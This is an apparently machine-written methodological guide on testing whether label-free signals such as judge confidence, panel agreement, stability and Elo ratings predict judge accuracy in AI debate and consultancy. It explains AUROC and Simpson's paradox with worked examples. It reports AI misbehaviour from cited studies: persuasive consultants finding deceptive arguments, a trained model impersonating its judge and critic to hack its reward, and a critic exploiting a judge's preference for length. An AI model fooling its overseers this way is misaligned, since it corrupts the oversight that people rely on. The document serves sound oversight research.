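# How to test whether signals that need no answer key predict judge accuracy in AI debates

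## Debates, judges and signals that need no answer key

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a judge who could not answer the question alone can still choose correctly after watching two well-informed opponents attack each other's claims.

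Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they already know. They collect judgments, each of which is one judge's verdict on one debate about one question, and call the share that matches the answer key judge accuracy. Many of the questions people most want help with have no answer key, so researchers use other signals, such as how sure the judge was or how often a debater wins. These signals are label-free proxies, meaning scores that anyone can compute without the correct answer and that people treat as a sign that the judgments are correct. A study on questions with known answers can partly settle whether a proxy is such a sign.

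### From question to verdict

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates on hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction short stories. They kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters read the story, and general knowledge was almost no help to the judge because the stories are fiction. In the main conditions, the debaters were people, many of them from a university debating team, standing in for AI systems more capable than any that existed at the time.

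The judge first reads the question and assigns a probability to each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. Each speech can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters quoted verbatim from the story. The software highlights these quotes so that the judge knows they are genuine. The stories average about 27,700 characters, so the judge sees very little of the text. On each turn, the judge updates the probabilities and either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round. The verdict is the answer with the higher final probability.

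Consultancy is the usual baseline. The judge talks to a single consultant, whom the researchers have told to argue for one of the two answers. That answer is correct half of the time. The consultant's length limit is twice a debater's, so the judge can read as much per round as in a debate.

One question from the study was used in both a debate and a consultancy. It asks why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the judge initially gave the correct answer a 50% probability. This fell to 30% after the opening statements, in which the debater for the wrong answer quoted Pashkov welcoming disturbances close to the United States. It then rose to 60%, and finally to 99% after the debater for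 the correct answer quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. In the consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer and never quoted that passage, even though the judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other side. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that some evidence was still hidden. Across the experiment, judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies.

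A protocol is the full set of rules that produces a judgment, including the format (debate or consultancy), the debaters and the kind of judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used science-fiction stories, but its debaters were language models, its debates always lasted three rounds, and in one version human judges only read the finished transcript. That is a different protocol from the one above, and replacing the human judge with a model would make a third.

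### Questions without a key

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match an answer key, so it can't be calculated without one. The facts of a case don't always supply a key. Two people can agree on every fact about a teacher who sees a struggling student cheat in an exam the student needs to pass, and still disagree about whether the teacher should ignore it. Questions of strategy eventually have outcomes, but an outcome is at best a noisy key. A firm that launches a product now never sees what would have happened if it had waited a year, and a sound decision can turn out badly through bad luck.

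The teacher's dilemma comes from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, and kept the 145 on which four language models gave consistent answers when the wording changed. The four models then debated one another on each question, with a weaker model as judge. The researchers write that they "cannot compute judge accuracy here", but they could compute who won, by how much, and how consistently the judge chose the same side.

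In their results, models won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. Yet when another model compared single arguments side by side, it rated the arguments *against* the debater's prior view as clearer and more relevant. The two signals, winning and rated quality, therefore conflicted, and nothing in the data could justify choosing one over the other to decide which verdicts to trust.

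The same group used verifiable claims in its next experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues explain that subjective questions could show whether debate changes people's beliefs, but that a change would not necessarily mean better judgment. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar science and technology.

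Before using debate on questions of value or strategy, it makes sense to test the proxy on questions with known answers. Researchers run the debates, compute the proxy without using the answers, and then check whether it separated right judgments from wrong ones. If the proxy fails, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere, and even if it passes, it may not work on a different kind of question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar requirement for training AI on stand-in tasks, where performance must reliably indicate performance on the real task and continue to do so in deployment.

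### How to calculate each proxy

Stated confidence is the easiest proxy to collect. When judges give a probability to each of two answers, confidence is the larger probability, which is 0.99 for the judge of the "Cool War" debate and 0.60 for the judge of the consultancy. It is easy to record the probability of the *correct* answer by mistake, which is 0.40 for the consultancy judge, but that number depends on the answer key and so can't be used as a proxy. Other studies ask the judge to pick an answer and then rate confidence from 0 to 100, with 0 meaning not at all confident. A rating of 50 on that scale does not mean that the judge considers both answers equally likely, so the two kinds of number should not go into the same column.

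Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Confidence varies even among judges of the same debate. Without the penalty, the two "Cool War" judges score about −0.01 and −1.32. Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting their honest beliefs. But scoring requires an answer key, so nobody can offer the same incentive on a moral dilemma. A study meant to inform such questions should probably collect at least some of its confidence ratings without the incentive.

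Measuring agreement among judges requires a panel of several people who read the same debate and vote independently. The simplest score is the share of the panel that chose the more popular answer. This score is coarse, since a panel of five can produce only 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Khan and colleagues, who had four to eight human judgments for each question under each protocol, also combined votes by adding up the judges' confidence in each answer and choosing the answer with the larger total. Dividing that total by the sum of all the confidences gives a finer measure of agreement. Both scores vary between questions, and between protocols on the same question, but every member of a panel gets the same value, including any dissenter. A score that varies between judgments is the share of the other panel members who chose the same answer as the judge. In a four-to-one split, each judge in the majority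 gets 0.75 and the dissenter gets 0.

A verdict is stable if it survives a change that should not affect it. One such change is to rerun the debate with the same debaters and have a judge decide again. The score for each question under each protocol is the share of runs that end in the most common verdict. In 2025, Carro and colleagues computed a looser version in which the debating models also varied between runs. Their judge chose the same side of a given dilemma 77.7% of the time in consultancy, 85.9% in debates where the second speaker could see the first speaker's latest argument, and 84.5% in debates where both wrote at once. They suspected that the judge's prior beliefs explained much of this consistency. That is a weakness of the proxy, because a judge who ignores the debate is perfectly stable.

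The other common change is to swap the speaking order. Khan and colleagues had their AI judges read every transcript twice, once in each order. Each judgment can then be scored 1 if the verdict stayed the same and 0 if it flipped. One of those judges, GPT-4-Turbo, sometimes flipped while remaining more than 98% confident both times, so a confident judge can still be unstable. Human judges remember what they have read, so it is better to show each order to half of the panel and compare the halves. If 80% of one half and 60% of the other choose answer A, stability is 1 minus the difference, or 0.8, and the score describes the question rather than any one judgment. Swapping works only if the debaters wrote simultaneously. If the second speaker replied to the first, the reversed transcript won't make sense, and the researchers must rerun the debate with the other side opening. The rerun is important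 because speaking order can affect the verdict. In the 2025 experiment, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models.

Researchers measure how much a judge's belief changes by recording the judge's view before and after the debate. If the views are probabilities, the score is the absolute difference between them, which was 0.49 for the "Cool War" debate and 0.10 for the consultancy. If the judge gives a verdict and a 0–100 rating, researchers can count the rating as positive for answer A and negative for answer B, so a judge who moves from B at 60 to A at 40 has shifted by 100 points. The score varies between judgments. To need no answer key, it must ignore whether the judge moved towards the truth, but published measures often include this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports two measures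 for people judging claims about COVID-19. The share of judges who switched answers needs no key, while the average shift in confidence towards the truth does. Among judges with mainstream views on the pandemic, more switched in consultancy (38.3%) than in debate (24.1%), but their confidence moved 12.6 points away from the truth in consultancy and 15.3 points towards it in debate.

Win rate and Elo rating describe the debaters. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, exchanging sides, and the researchers average the two results. A debater that wins 70% of the time on one set of assignments and 50% on the other has a win rate of 0.60. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put many debaters on a single scale. If two debaters have ratings E₁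 and E₂, the model predicts that the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

and a computer searches for the ratings whose predictions lie closest to the observed win rates, by squared error. In the 2025 experiment the strongest debater, OpenAI's o3, had a rating of 110.7 in simultaneous debates and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.9, a gap that corresponds to o3 winning about 64% of their meetings. Only gaps carry meaning, because the zero point is arbitrary, and a different judge can produce different ratings from the same debates. As overall measures of a debater's strength, both scores vary only between protocols. They cannot mark one judgment under a protocol as more trustworthy than another, although Khan and colleagues did find that debaters with higher ratings produced higher judge accuracy.

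### An example data set

The table below uses invented data. Six judges each decide both questions, one after a debate and the other after a consultancy. The correct answers are A for question 1 and B for question 2. The consultant argues for A both times, so is right on question 1 and wrong on question 2. Confidence is the probability that a judge gives to their chosen answer, and panel agreement is the share of the three judges on a panel who chose the more popular answer.

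| Question | Protocol | Judge | Verdict | Confidence | Panel agreement | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debate | J1 | A | 0.90 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1 | Debate | J2 | A | 0.80 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1 | Debate | J3 | B | 0.60 | 0.67 | No |
| 1 | Consultancy | J4 | A | 0.70 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | Consultancy | J5 | A | 0.85 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | Consultancy | J6 | A | 0.75 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | Debate | J4 | B | 0.65 | 0.67 | Yes |
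| 2 | Debate | J5 | A | 0.70 | 0.67 | No |
| 2 | Debate | J6 | B | 0.75 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 2 | Consultancy | J1 | A | 0.80 | 1.00 | No |
| 2 | Consultancy | J2 | A | 0.65 | 1.00 | No |
| 2 | Consultancy | J3 | A | 0.60 | 1.00 | No |

Each row is one judgment. If the two questions were moral dilemmas, the researchers could fill in every column except the last. Judge accuracy is 4 out of 6 under debate and 3 out of 6 under consultancy, but panel agreement is higher under consultancy because all three judges followed the consultant each time. Confidence can differ in every row, while each block of three rows shares one panel agreement value, so J3, who alone chose B on question 1, has the same 0.67 as the two judges who were right. A column for the debaters' Elo rating would have the same number in all six debate rows and be blank in the consultancy rows, because the consultant has no opponent.

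## Decide whether the claim is about single questions or whole protocols

An Elo rating can't show which verdicts under a protocol are trustworthy, but it might still help someone choose between two debaters. These uses need different evidence, so researchers should decide which one the proxy is for before they collect any data.

Suppose a company settles thousands of questions by human-judged debate and can send only a tenth of the verdicts to an expert. To choose which ones, it needs question-level analysis, which tests whether the proxy is higher for correct judgments than for wrong ones. The unit of analysis is one judgment. If the company is instead choosing between two debating models, or between debate and consultancy, it needs protocol-level analysis, which tests whether protocols with a higher average proxy also have higher judge accuracy. The unit is then a protocol, so a thousand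 judgments under one protocol provide a single data point.

One experiment can support both kinds of decision. Carro and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 human decisions, using the individual judgment as the unit. Highly confident judgments after a debate were more reliable, which is a reason to keep confident verdicts and check the others. Debate also raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is a reason to prefer debate. Neither result shows that a format in which judges feel surer is more accurate. Testing that third claim would take many protocols.

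### Why neither result implies the other

Suppose 80 of 100 judgments under debate are correct, and judges report a confidence of 0.80 when they are right and 0.60 when they are wrong. Their average confidence is 0.76. Under consultancy, only 60 of 100 judgments are correct, and judges report 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong, for an average of 0.91. Within each format, confidence perfectly separates correct judgments from incorrect ones. Yet judges are more confident on average under consultancy, where they are less accurate, perhaps because a consultant sounds more convincing without an opponent.

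These numbers also show why a cut-off from one protocol may fail in another. Someone who pooled all 200 judgments and kept those above 0.82 would throw away every debate verdict and keep every consultancy verdict. Accuracy among the kept judgments would be 60%, compared with 70% for the whole pool. (Pooling questions of unequal difficulty causes a similar problem, which is the reason for within-question AUROC.)

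A signal can also predict accuracy across protocols but not within them. For example, three debate protocols might have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and average confidences of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, which is a perfect correlation. Within each protocol, however, judges might be equally confident whether they are right or wrong. Confidence would then help someone choose a protocol, but not decide which of its verdicts to check. Relying on the protocol averages for that decision would be an ecological fallacy, which means drawing a conclusion about individual cases from a relation between group averages.

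AI judges can agree poorly with people on single verdicts and still rank systems much as people do. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five AI judges each decided about 4,000 contests between nine AI systems. Their agreement with human votes on single verdicts was low, with a median kappa of 0.217 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Rankings built from these verdicts had a median rank correlation of 0.667 with the human ranking, which corresponds to about 30 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a more extreme case from research on conversational systems, where the rankings matched perfectly while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. This is possible because errors on single items can cancel out in an average.

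Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that a majority vote by a panel of judges doesn't guarantee a reliable verdict on any particular item either. Their label-free risk score is meant partly to catch items on which the panel largely agrees but may still be wrong.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

The best-known protocol-level result about debate comes from Khan and colleagues, who ran their experiments around the turn of 2024 on models that are now several generations old. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some debaters used best-of-N sampling, which means they wrote N candidate arguments and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Like the judge, this second model had no access to the story. Other debaters revised their arguments after receiving critiques.

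These debaters played one another in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from the 80 resulting win rates, without using the answer key. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 different questions, and the researchers measured how often the judge was right. The judge was right more often when the debaters had higher ratings. Using separate questions for the two steps was a good decision, because a quirk of one set could otherwise have raised both the ratings and the accuracy.

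The researchers also used the answer key to calculate two more ratings for each debater, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect answers. Debaters were more persuasive when defending correct answers, and the gap was wider for debaters with higher overall ratings. When a debater faces a copy of itself, both sides are equally skilled, so the winner depends mainly on this gap. This explains how a rating calculated without the answer key can correlate with judge accuracy.

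For consultants, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive. Those defending wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers, so the extra sampling mostly helped them find deceptive arguments.

The trend across the 20 debaters may be due in large part to differences among just four language models, since the underlying model was the strongest indicator of persuasiveness. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding search systems of varied quality can inflate a correlation even when the measure can't separate the best systems. Adding a few very weak debaters to a set of good ones could have the same effect. The number of protocols and the noise in their averages also limit what any such correlation can establish.

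There is much less evidence about human judges. Khan and colleagues tested people with their main debater, which had an Elo rating of 141 from AI judges, and with two weaker debaters rated 79 and −60. Human accuracy was lower with both weaker debaters, but it was very similar for the two of them, although the gap between their ratings was more than twice the gap between 141 and 79. People and AI judges probably find different things persuasive. The batches of questions also differed, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

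Later work supports the contrast between formats, with some qualifications. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in the consultancy experiment was too easy to exploit because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He and his collaborators therefore trained a calibrated judge and fine-tuned a model to debate for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They measured the model's skill by its win rate against versions of itself saved during training. Debate was the only format in which more skilled models significantly improved judge accuracy.

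Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar divergence when training a model on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution, a weaker AI judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes that accepted it. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions and the quality of the judge's verdicts fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. When a critic argued against each solution, the reward rose less and the judge's performance held up for much longer. If each stage of training counts as a protocol, the judge's average approval was a misleading proxy in the version without a critic, because someone relying on it with no answer key would have kept training long past the best point.

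Adding an opponent doesn't guarantee a useful proxy, though, because a win rate can rise for reasons unrelated to who is right. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Khan and colleagues had likewise found that longer arguments raised Elo ratings, so they imposed strict word limits.

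### Six protocols and a change of sign

The invented figures below exaggerate the pattern that Khan and colleagues found. Each row is one protocol.

| Format | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 40% | 70% |
| Debate | 50% | 75% |
| Debate | 60% | 80% |
| Consultancy | 60% | 65% |
| Consultancy | 70% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 80% | 55% |

The correlation between win rate and accuracy is +1 among the debate protocols and −1 among the consultancy protocols. Pooling all six gives −0.68. A researcher who reported only the pooled figure would conclude that persuasiveness predicts lower accuracy, which is false for debate. The pooled figure also doesn't help anyone choose a protocol. The protocol with the highest win rate has the lowest accuracy (55%), but the one with the lowest win rate has an accuracy of only 70%, and the most accurate protocol has a win rate between those two.

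If the consultancy accuracies were 55%, 60% and 65% instead, the correlation would be +1 in both formats but still −0.38 in the pooled data. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation points the same way within every group but vanishes or reverses in the combined data. It happens here because consultancy has higher win rates and lower accuracy overall, and this difference between the formats outweighs the trend within each one. In the original table, the correlations within the two formats have opposite signs, so averaging them gives zero, which describes neither format.

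The underlying problem is that debater and consultant win rates measure different things. A debater's win rate depends on its opponents. A 60% win rate means it beat a particular set of opponents 60% of the time, and against a copy of itself the same debater would win exactly half the time, however accurate the judge is. A consultant has no opponent, so its win rate is how often the judge believes it.

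This also ties a consultant's win rate to accuracy by arithmetic. Let *t* be the share of cases in which the judge sides with a consultant defending the true answer, and *f* the share in which the judge sides with one defending the false answer. With each assignment making up half of the cases,

win rate = (*t* + *f*) / 2

accuracy = (*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

Since *t* can't exceed 1, a win rate of 50% or more caps accuracy at 150% minus the win rate. If a consultant wins 80% of the time, accuracy can be at most 70%, and if it wins every time, accuracy is exactly 50%. At the 90% win rate Michael mentioned, the cap is 60%, and Khan and colleagues reported 54% accuracy for AI judges in consultancy. Some of the fall in accuracy at high win rates is therefore built into the measure, whereas debate has no such cap.

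A study should estimate the relation separately for each format and word its claim to match, for example "among three-round debates with different debating models, a higher win rate goes with higher accuracy". A proxy meant to choose between debate and consultancy needs a scale that means the same thing in both. Judge confidence comes closer to this than win rate does, but the earlier example shows that it can still mislead.

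### Which accuracy to predict

So far, accuracy has meant the share of verdicts that match the answer key. This target makes sense when researchers assign the answers and put the correct one in each position half the time. It makes less sense when an AI chooses which answer to defend, because the AI may be right much more than half the time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used such a design for programming and logic problems. A strong model proposes an answer, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In debate, a critic agrees or disagrees with the proposer before the judge decides. In "open consultancy", the judge hears only the proposer. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 60.8% without evaluating any answers. The researchers worried that raw accuracy would make consultancy look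 better than it is, because judges there tend to agree with the proposer, so they reported macro-F1 instead.

The F1 score for one kind of verdict, such as "correct", is twice the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, divided by the sum of the times the judge gave it and the times the judge should have given it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The judge who always agrees scores 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

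Balanced accuracy also removes the advantage. It is the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong answers, which is again (*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2, where *t* and *f* are now the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong proposals. The table compares the three measures for hypothetical judges of a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
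|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 60.8% | 50% | 0.378 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50% | 0.494 |
| Has some insight | 60% | 40% | 60.0% | 60% | 0.593 |

Raw accuracy puts the judge who always agrees slightly ahead of the only judge who can tell right answers from wrong ones. Macro-F1 corrects that, but it puts the coin-flipper well ahead of the judge who always agrees because the coin-flipper's verdicts are more evenly split, even though neither judge has any information about the answers. If consultancy makes judges tend to agree and debate does not, macro-F1 could favour debate even when neither helps. Balanced accuracy gives both uninformed judges 50%.

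When other researchers raised this objection in 2026, the team recalculated its results. On programming problems with the larger pair of Qwen models, debate led consultancy by 7.6 percentage points in accuracy and 14.3 in balanced accuracy, close to the 14 points the team had originally reported in macro-F1. Most of the results that had favoured debate still did, but the choice of measure nearly doubled the apparent benefit.

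Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for using balanced accuracy when one kind of answer is more common than the other. In one of their examples, only 8.3% of responses break a safety rule. A judge that catches 76% of violations has lower raw accuracy than one that catches 57% (85% against 90%), because it raises more false alarms on the many harmless responses. Its balanced accuracy is higher, at 81% against 75%. They also note that raw accuracy is suitable for head-to-head comparisons, where the labels are balanced by design.

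The choice of accuracy measure therefore matters little when a study assigns the answers. Random assignment can still give some judges more honest consultants than others, as happened to Khan and colleagues. They handled this by averaging each judge's accuracy with correct and incorrect consultants, which gives balanced accuracy. When the AI picks its own answer, balanced accuracy is the better protocol-level target, and it helps to report *t* and *f* alongside it. The choice doesn't arise in the same form for single questions, because each judgment is either right or wrong. But there is a related problem when the judge always agrees with the proposer, because any proxy that predicts whether the *proposer* is right will then look like a proxy for good judging.

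### The advantage of arguing for the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses any answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose answers to a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose correctly over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would be just as accurate while providing no oversight. Its accuracy would fall sharply with a deceptive AI.

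Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. The researchers run the protocol twice on each question, with the AI defending the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. If *p*₁ is the judge's probability for the true answer after the truthful run, and *p*₀ is the judge's probability for the false answer after the untruthful run, then

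agent score difference = log *p*₁ − log *p*₀.

With *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₀ = 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both equal 1, so the difference is 0, which is the right score for a protocol that rewards lies and truth equally.

In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the two runs produce the same transcript, since the opponent always takes the other side. Then *p*₀ = 1 − *p*₁, and the agent score difference depends only on the probability the judge gives to the truth. In consultancy, the two kinds of target can give different results. A judge who gives 0.8 to a truthful consultant and 0.6 to a lying one sides with the consultant both times, and so is right half of the time, no better than chance. But an AI rewarded with the judge's probability would still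 score higher by telling the truth, so the protocol has some value for training that accuracy doesn't measure.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as judge. They used squared errors for scoring instead of logarithms, which can become infinite. The differences were 1.37 to 1.42 for the four versions of debate, 1.24 for a judge working alone, and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. In debate, the differences were larger when the AIs were more persuasive, much as Khan and colleagues had found for accuracy. Consultancy showed no significant trend.

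The argument is convincing for training, where the question is which behaviour the judge's reward will encourage. Even then, *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* uses as its final measure how often the proposing model is right after training, which need not match the judge's accuracy. Judge accuracy is still the natural target for someone deciding whether to act on a verdict, because they need to know whether that verdict is right, and a comparison with a run in which the AI argued the other side doesn't tell them.

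OpenTrust is also much less of a threat when researchers assign the answers. If they assign true and false answers equally often, a judge who believes every consultant scores exactly 50%. More generally, accuracy in this design is 50% plus half of *t* − *f*, where *t* − *f* is how much more often the AI wins when it defends the truth. Accuracy therefore already measures the advantage of truthful over false arguers, using verdicts instead of log-probabilities. A study of human judges can use accuracy as its main target and calculate the agent score difference as a second one, provided that it records probabilities and runs each consultancy question both ways with different judges.

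Models trained to be honest sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, a problem Khan and colleagues met while developing their debaters. Concessions can distort both targets. If a debater conceded every time it had to defend a wrong answer, the judge would always be right and the truthful side would have an enormous advantage, but neither number would measure what happens when the liar tries to win. Researchers should count the concessions and repeat the analysis without those debates.

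## Measure whether the proxy ranks correct judgments above wrong ones

The usual measure for question-level analysis is AUROC, the probability that a random correct judgment has a higher proxy score than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and 1 means every correct judgment scores above every wrong one. Below 0.5, wrong judgments tend to score higher than correct ones. AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a graph described below, but you can calculate it without the graph.

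### Eight judgments by hand

Suppose five judgments are correct, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and three are wrong, with confidences of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60. That makes 5 × 3 = 15 pairs of one correct and one wrong judgment. A pair scores 1 point if the correct judgment has the higher confidence, half a point if the confidences are tied and 0 otherwise.

| Confidence of wrong judgment | Correct judgments above it | Correct judgments tied with it | Points |
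|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |

The total is 11 points, so AUROC is 11/15, or 0.73. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, scored pairs this way for a reader who rated 109 brain scans from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans formed 2,958 pairs, which earned 2,642 points, for an AUROC of 0.893. They also explained that AUROC equals the Wilcoxon statistic, a standard test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

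AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all eight confidences, multiplying them by 100 or converting them to odds keeps that order, so AUROC stays at 0.73. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a weakness, because a model that inflates all its confidences equally keeps the same AUROC. It is mostly an advantage for choosing which verdicts to check, since a ranking is enough for that.

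The rescaling must preserve the order, though. If every confidence in the example rose by 0.2 but was capped at 1, three correct judgments and one wrong one would tie at the top, and AUROC would fall to 0.67. The rescaling must also be the same for every judge. Suppose one judge made both of the 0.60 judgments, and a more generous judge would have given them 0.90. Changing only those two confidences to 0.90 lowers AUROC to 0.70, even though the two judgments still tie with each other.

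### Ties and coarse scales

A panel of three judges choosing between two answers can only split 3–0 or 2–1. Suppose 100 panels each decide one debate, and the majority is right in 80. Of the 80 right majorities, 60 are unanimous, and of the 20 wrong ones, 8 are. Pairing each right majority with each wrong one gives 1,600 pairs. The right majority has more agreement in 720 pairs and less in 160, and the other 720 are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (720 + 360)/1,600, or 0.675.

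With so many ties, the result depends heavily on how they are counted. Giving them no credit would produce 0.45, which looks worse than guessing. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that, for any score with two levels, counting ties as half gives the average of two shares, while giving them no credit gives the product. Here, those are the share of right majorities that are unanimous (0.75) and the share of wrong majorities that are split (0.60). Most of the software Muschelli checked counted ties as half, but two commands in the statistics program Stata returned 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data. The formula in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) also gives no credit for ties, which would matter little for a continuous score but a lot for a panel of three. Running the eight judgments above through the software should return 0.733. A result of 0.667 means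 that it gives ties no credit.

AUROC also depends on what researchers count as one case. The 0.675 above is for majority verdicts. For all 300 individual judgments in the same panels, AUROC is 0.71 if each judge is given the panel's level of agreement, and 0.73 if each is given the share of the other two judges who agreed with that judge. A study that compares agreement with individual confidence should therefore use individual judgments for both.

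A coarse score usually loses some of the information in a finer one. When Hanley and McNeil fitted a smooth curve to their five-point ratings, the AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.911. The loss can be much larger with only two levels. If a normally distributed score has an AUROC of 0.70, splitting it into "high" and "low" at the best possible point reduces the AUROC to 0.64, and splitting it so that 90% of correct judgments count as "high" reduces it to 0.60.

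A larger panel makes agreement a finer and less noisy score. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured agreement among repeated answers from the same language model. On science and technology questions, agreement had an AUROC of 0.67 with two answers and 0.76 with eight. The model's stated confidence reached 0.74 with a single answer. An equal mix of agreement and confidence reached 0.80 with two answers, higher than either signal alone with eight. If confidence beats agreement in a test, the reason may therefore be the size of the panel more than agreement itself, and agreement may still add information.

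A scale with many points may also be coarse in practice. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to answer quiz questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases. AUROC was still between 0.74 and 0.88. On a measure that adjusts for accuracy, every model did better with a 0–20 scale than with 0–100, while a 0–5 scale was too coarse. Human judges may behave differently, so it is worth piloting the scale and reporting the share of tied pairs.

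### From correlation to AUROC

Many studies report a correlation instead. The point-biserial correlation, *r*, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the proxy score and a variable that is 1 for correct judgments and 0 for wrong ones. It can be converted to AUROC if the scores of correct and wrong judgments both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Let *d* be the difference between the two mean scores, divided by their common standard deviation, and let *p* be judge accuracy. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, gives the conversions

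r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores. Their difference has a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(*d*/√2). Accuracy appears only in the formula for *r*.

To go from *r* to AUROC, the formula for *r* can be rearranged as

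d = r / √(p(1 − p)(1 − r²)).

If *r* is 0.2 and accuracy is 75%, then *d* is 0.2/√(0.1875 × 0.96), or 0.47, and AUROC is Φ(0.33), or 0.63. The table gives the result for other values.

| Judge accuracy | AUROC if r = 0.1 | AUROC if r = 0.2 | AUROC if r = 0.3 | r if AUROC = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
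| 95% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

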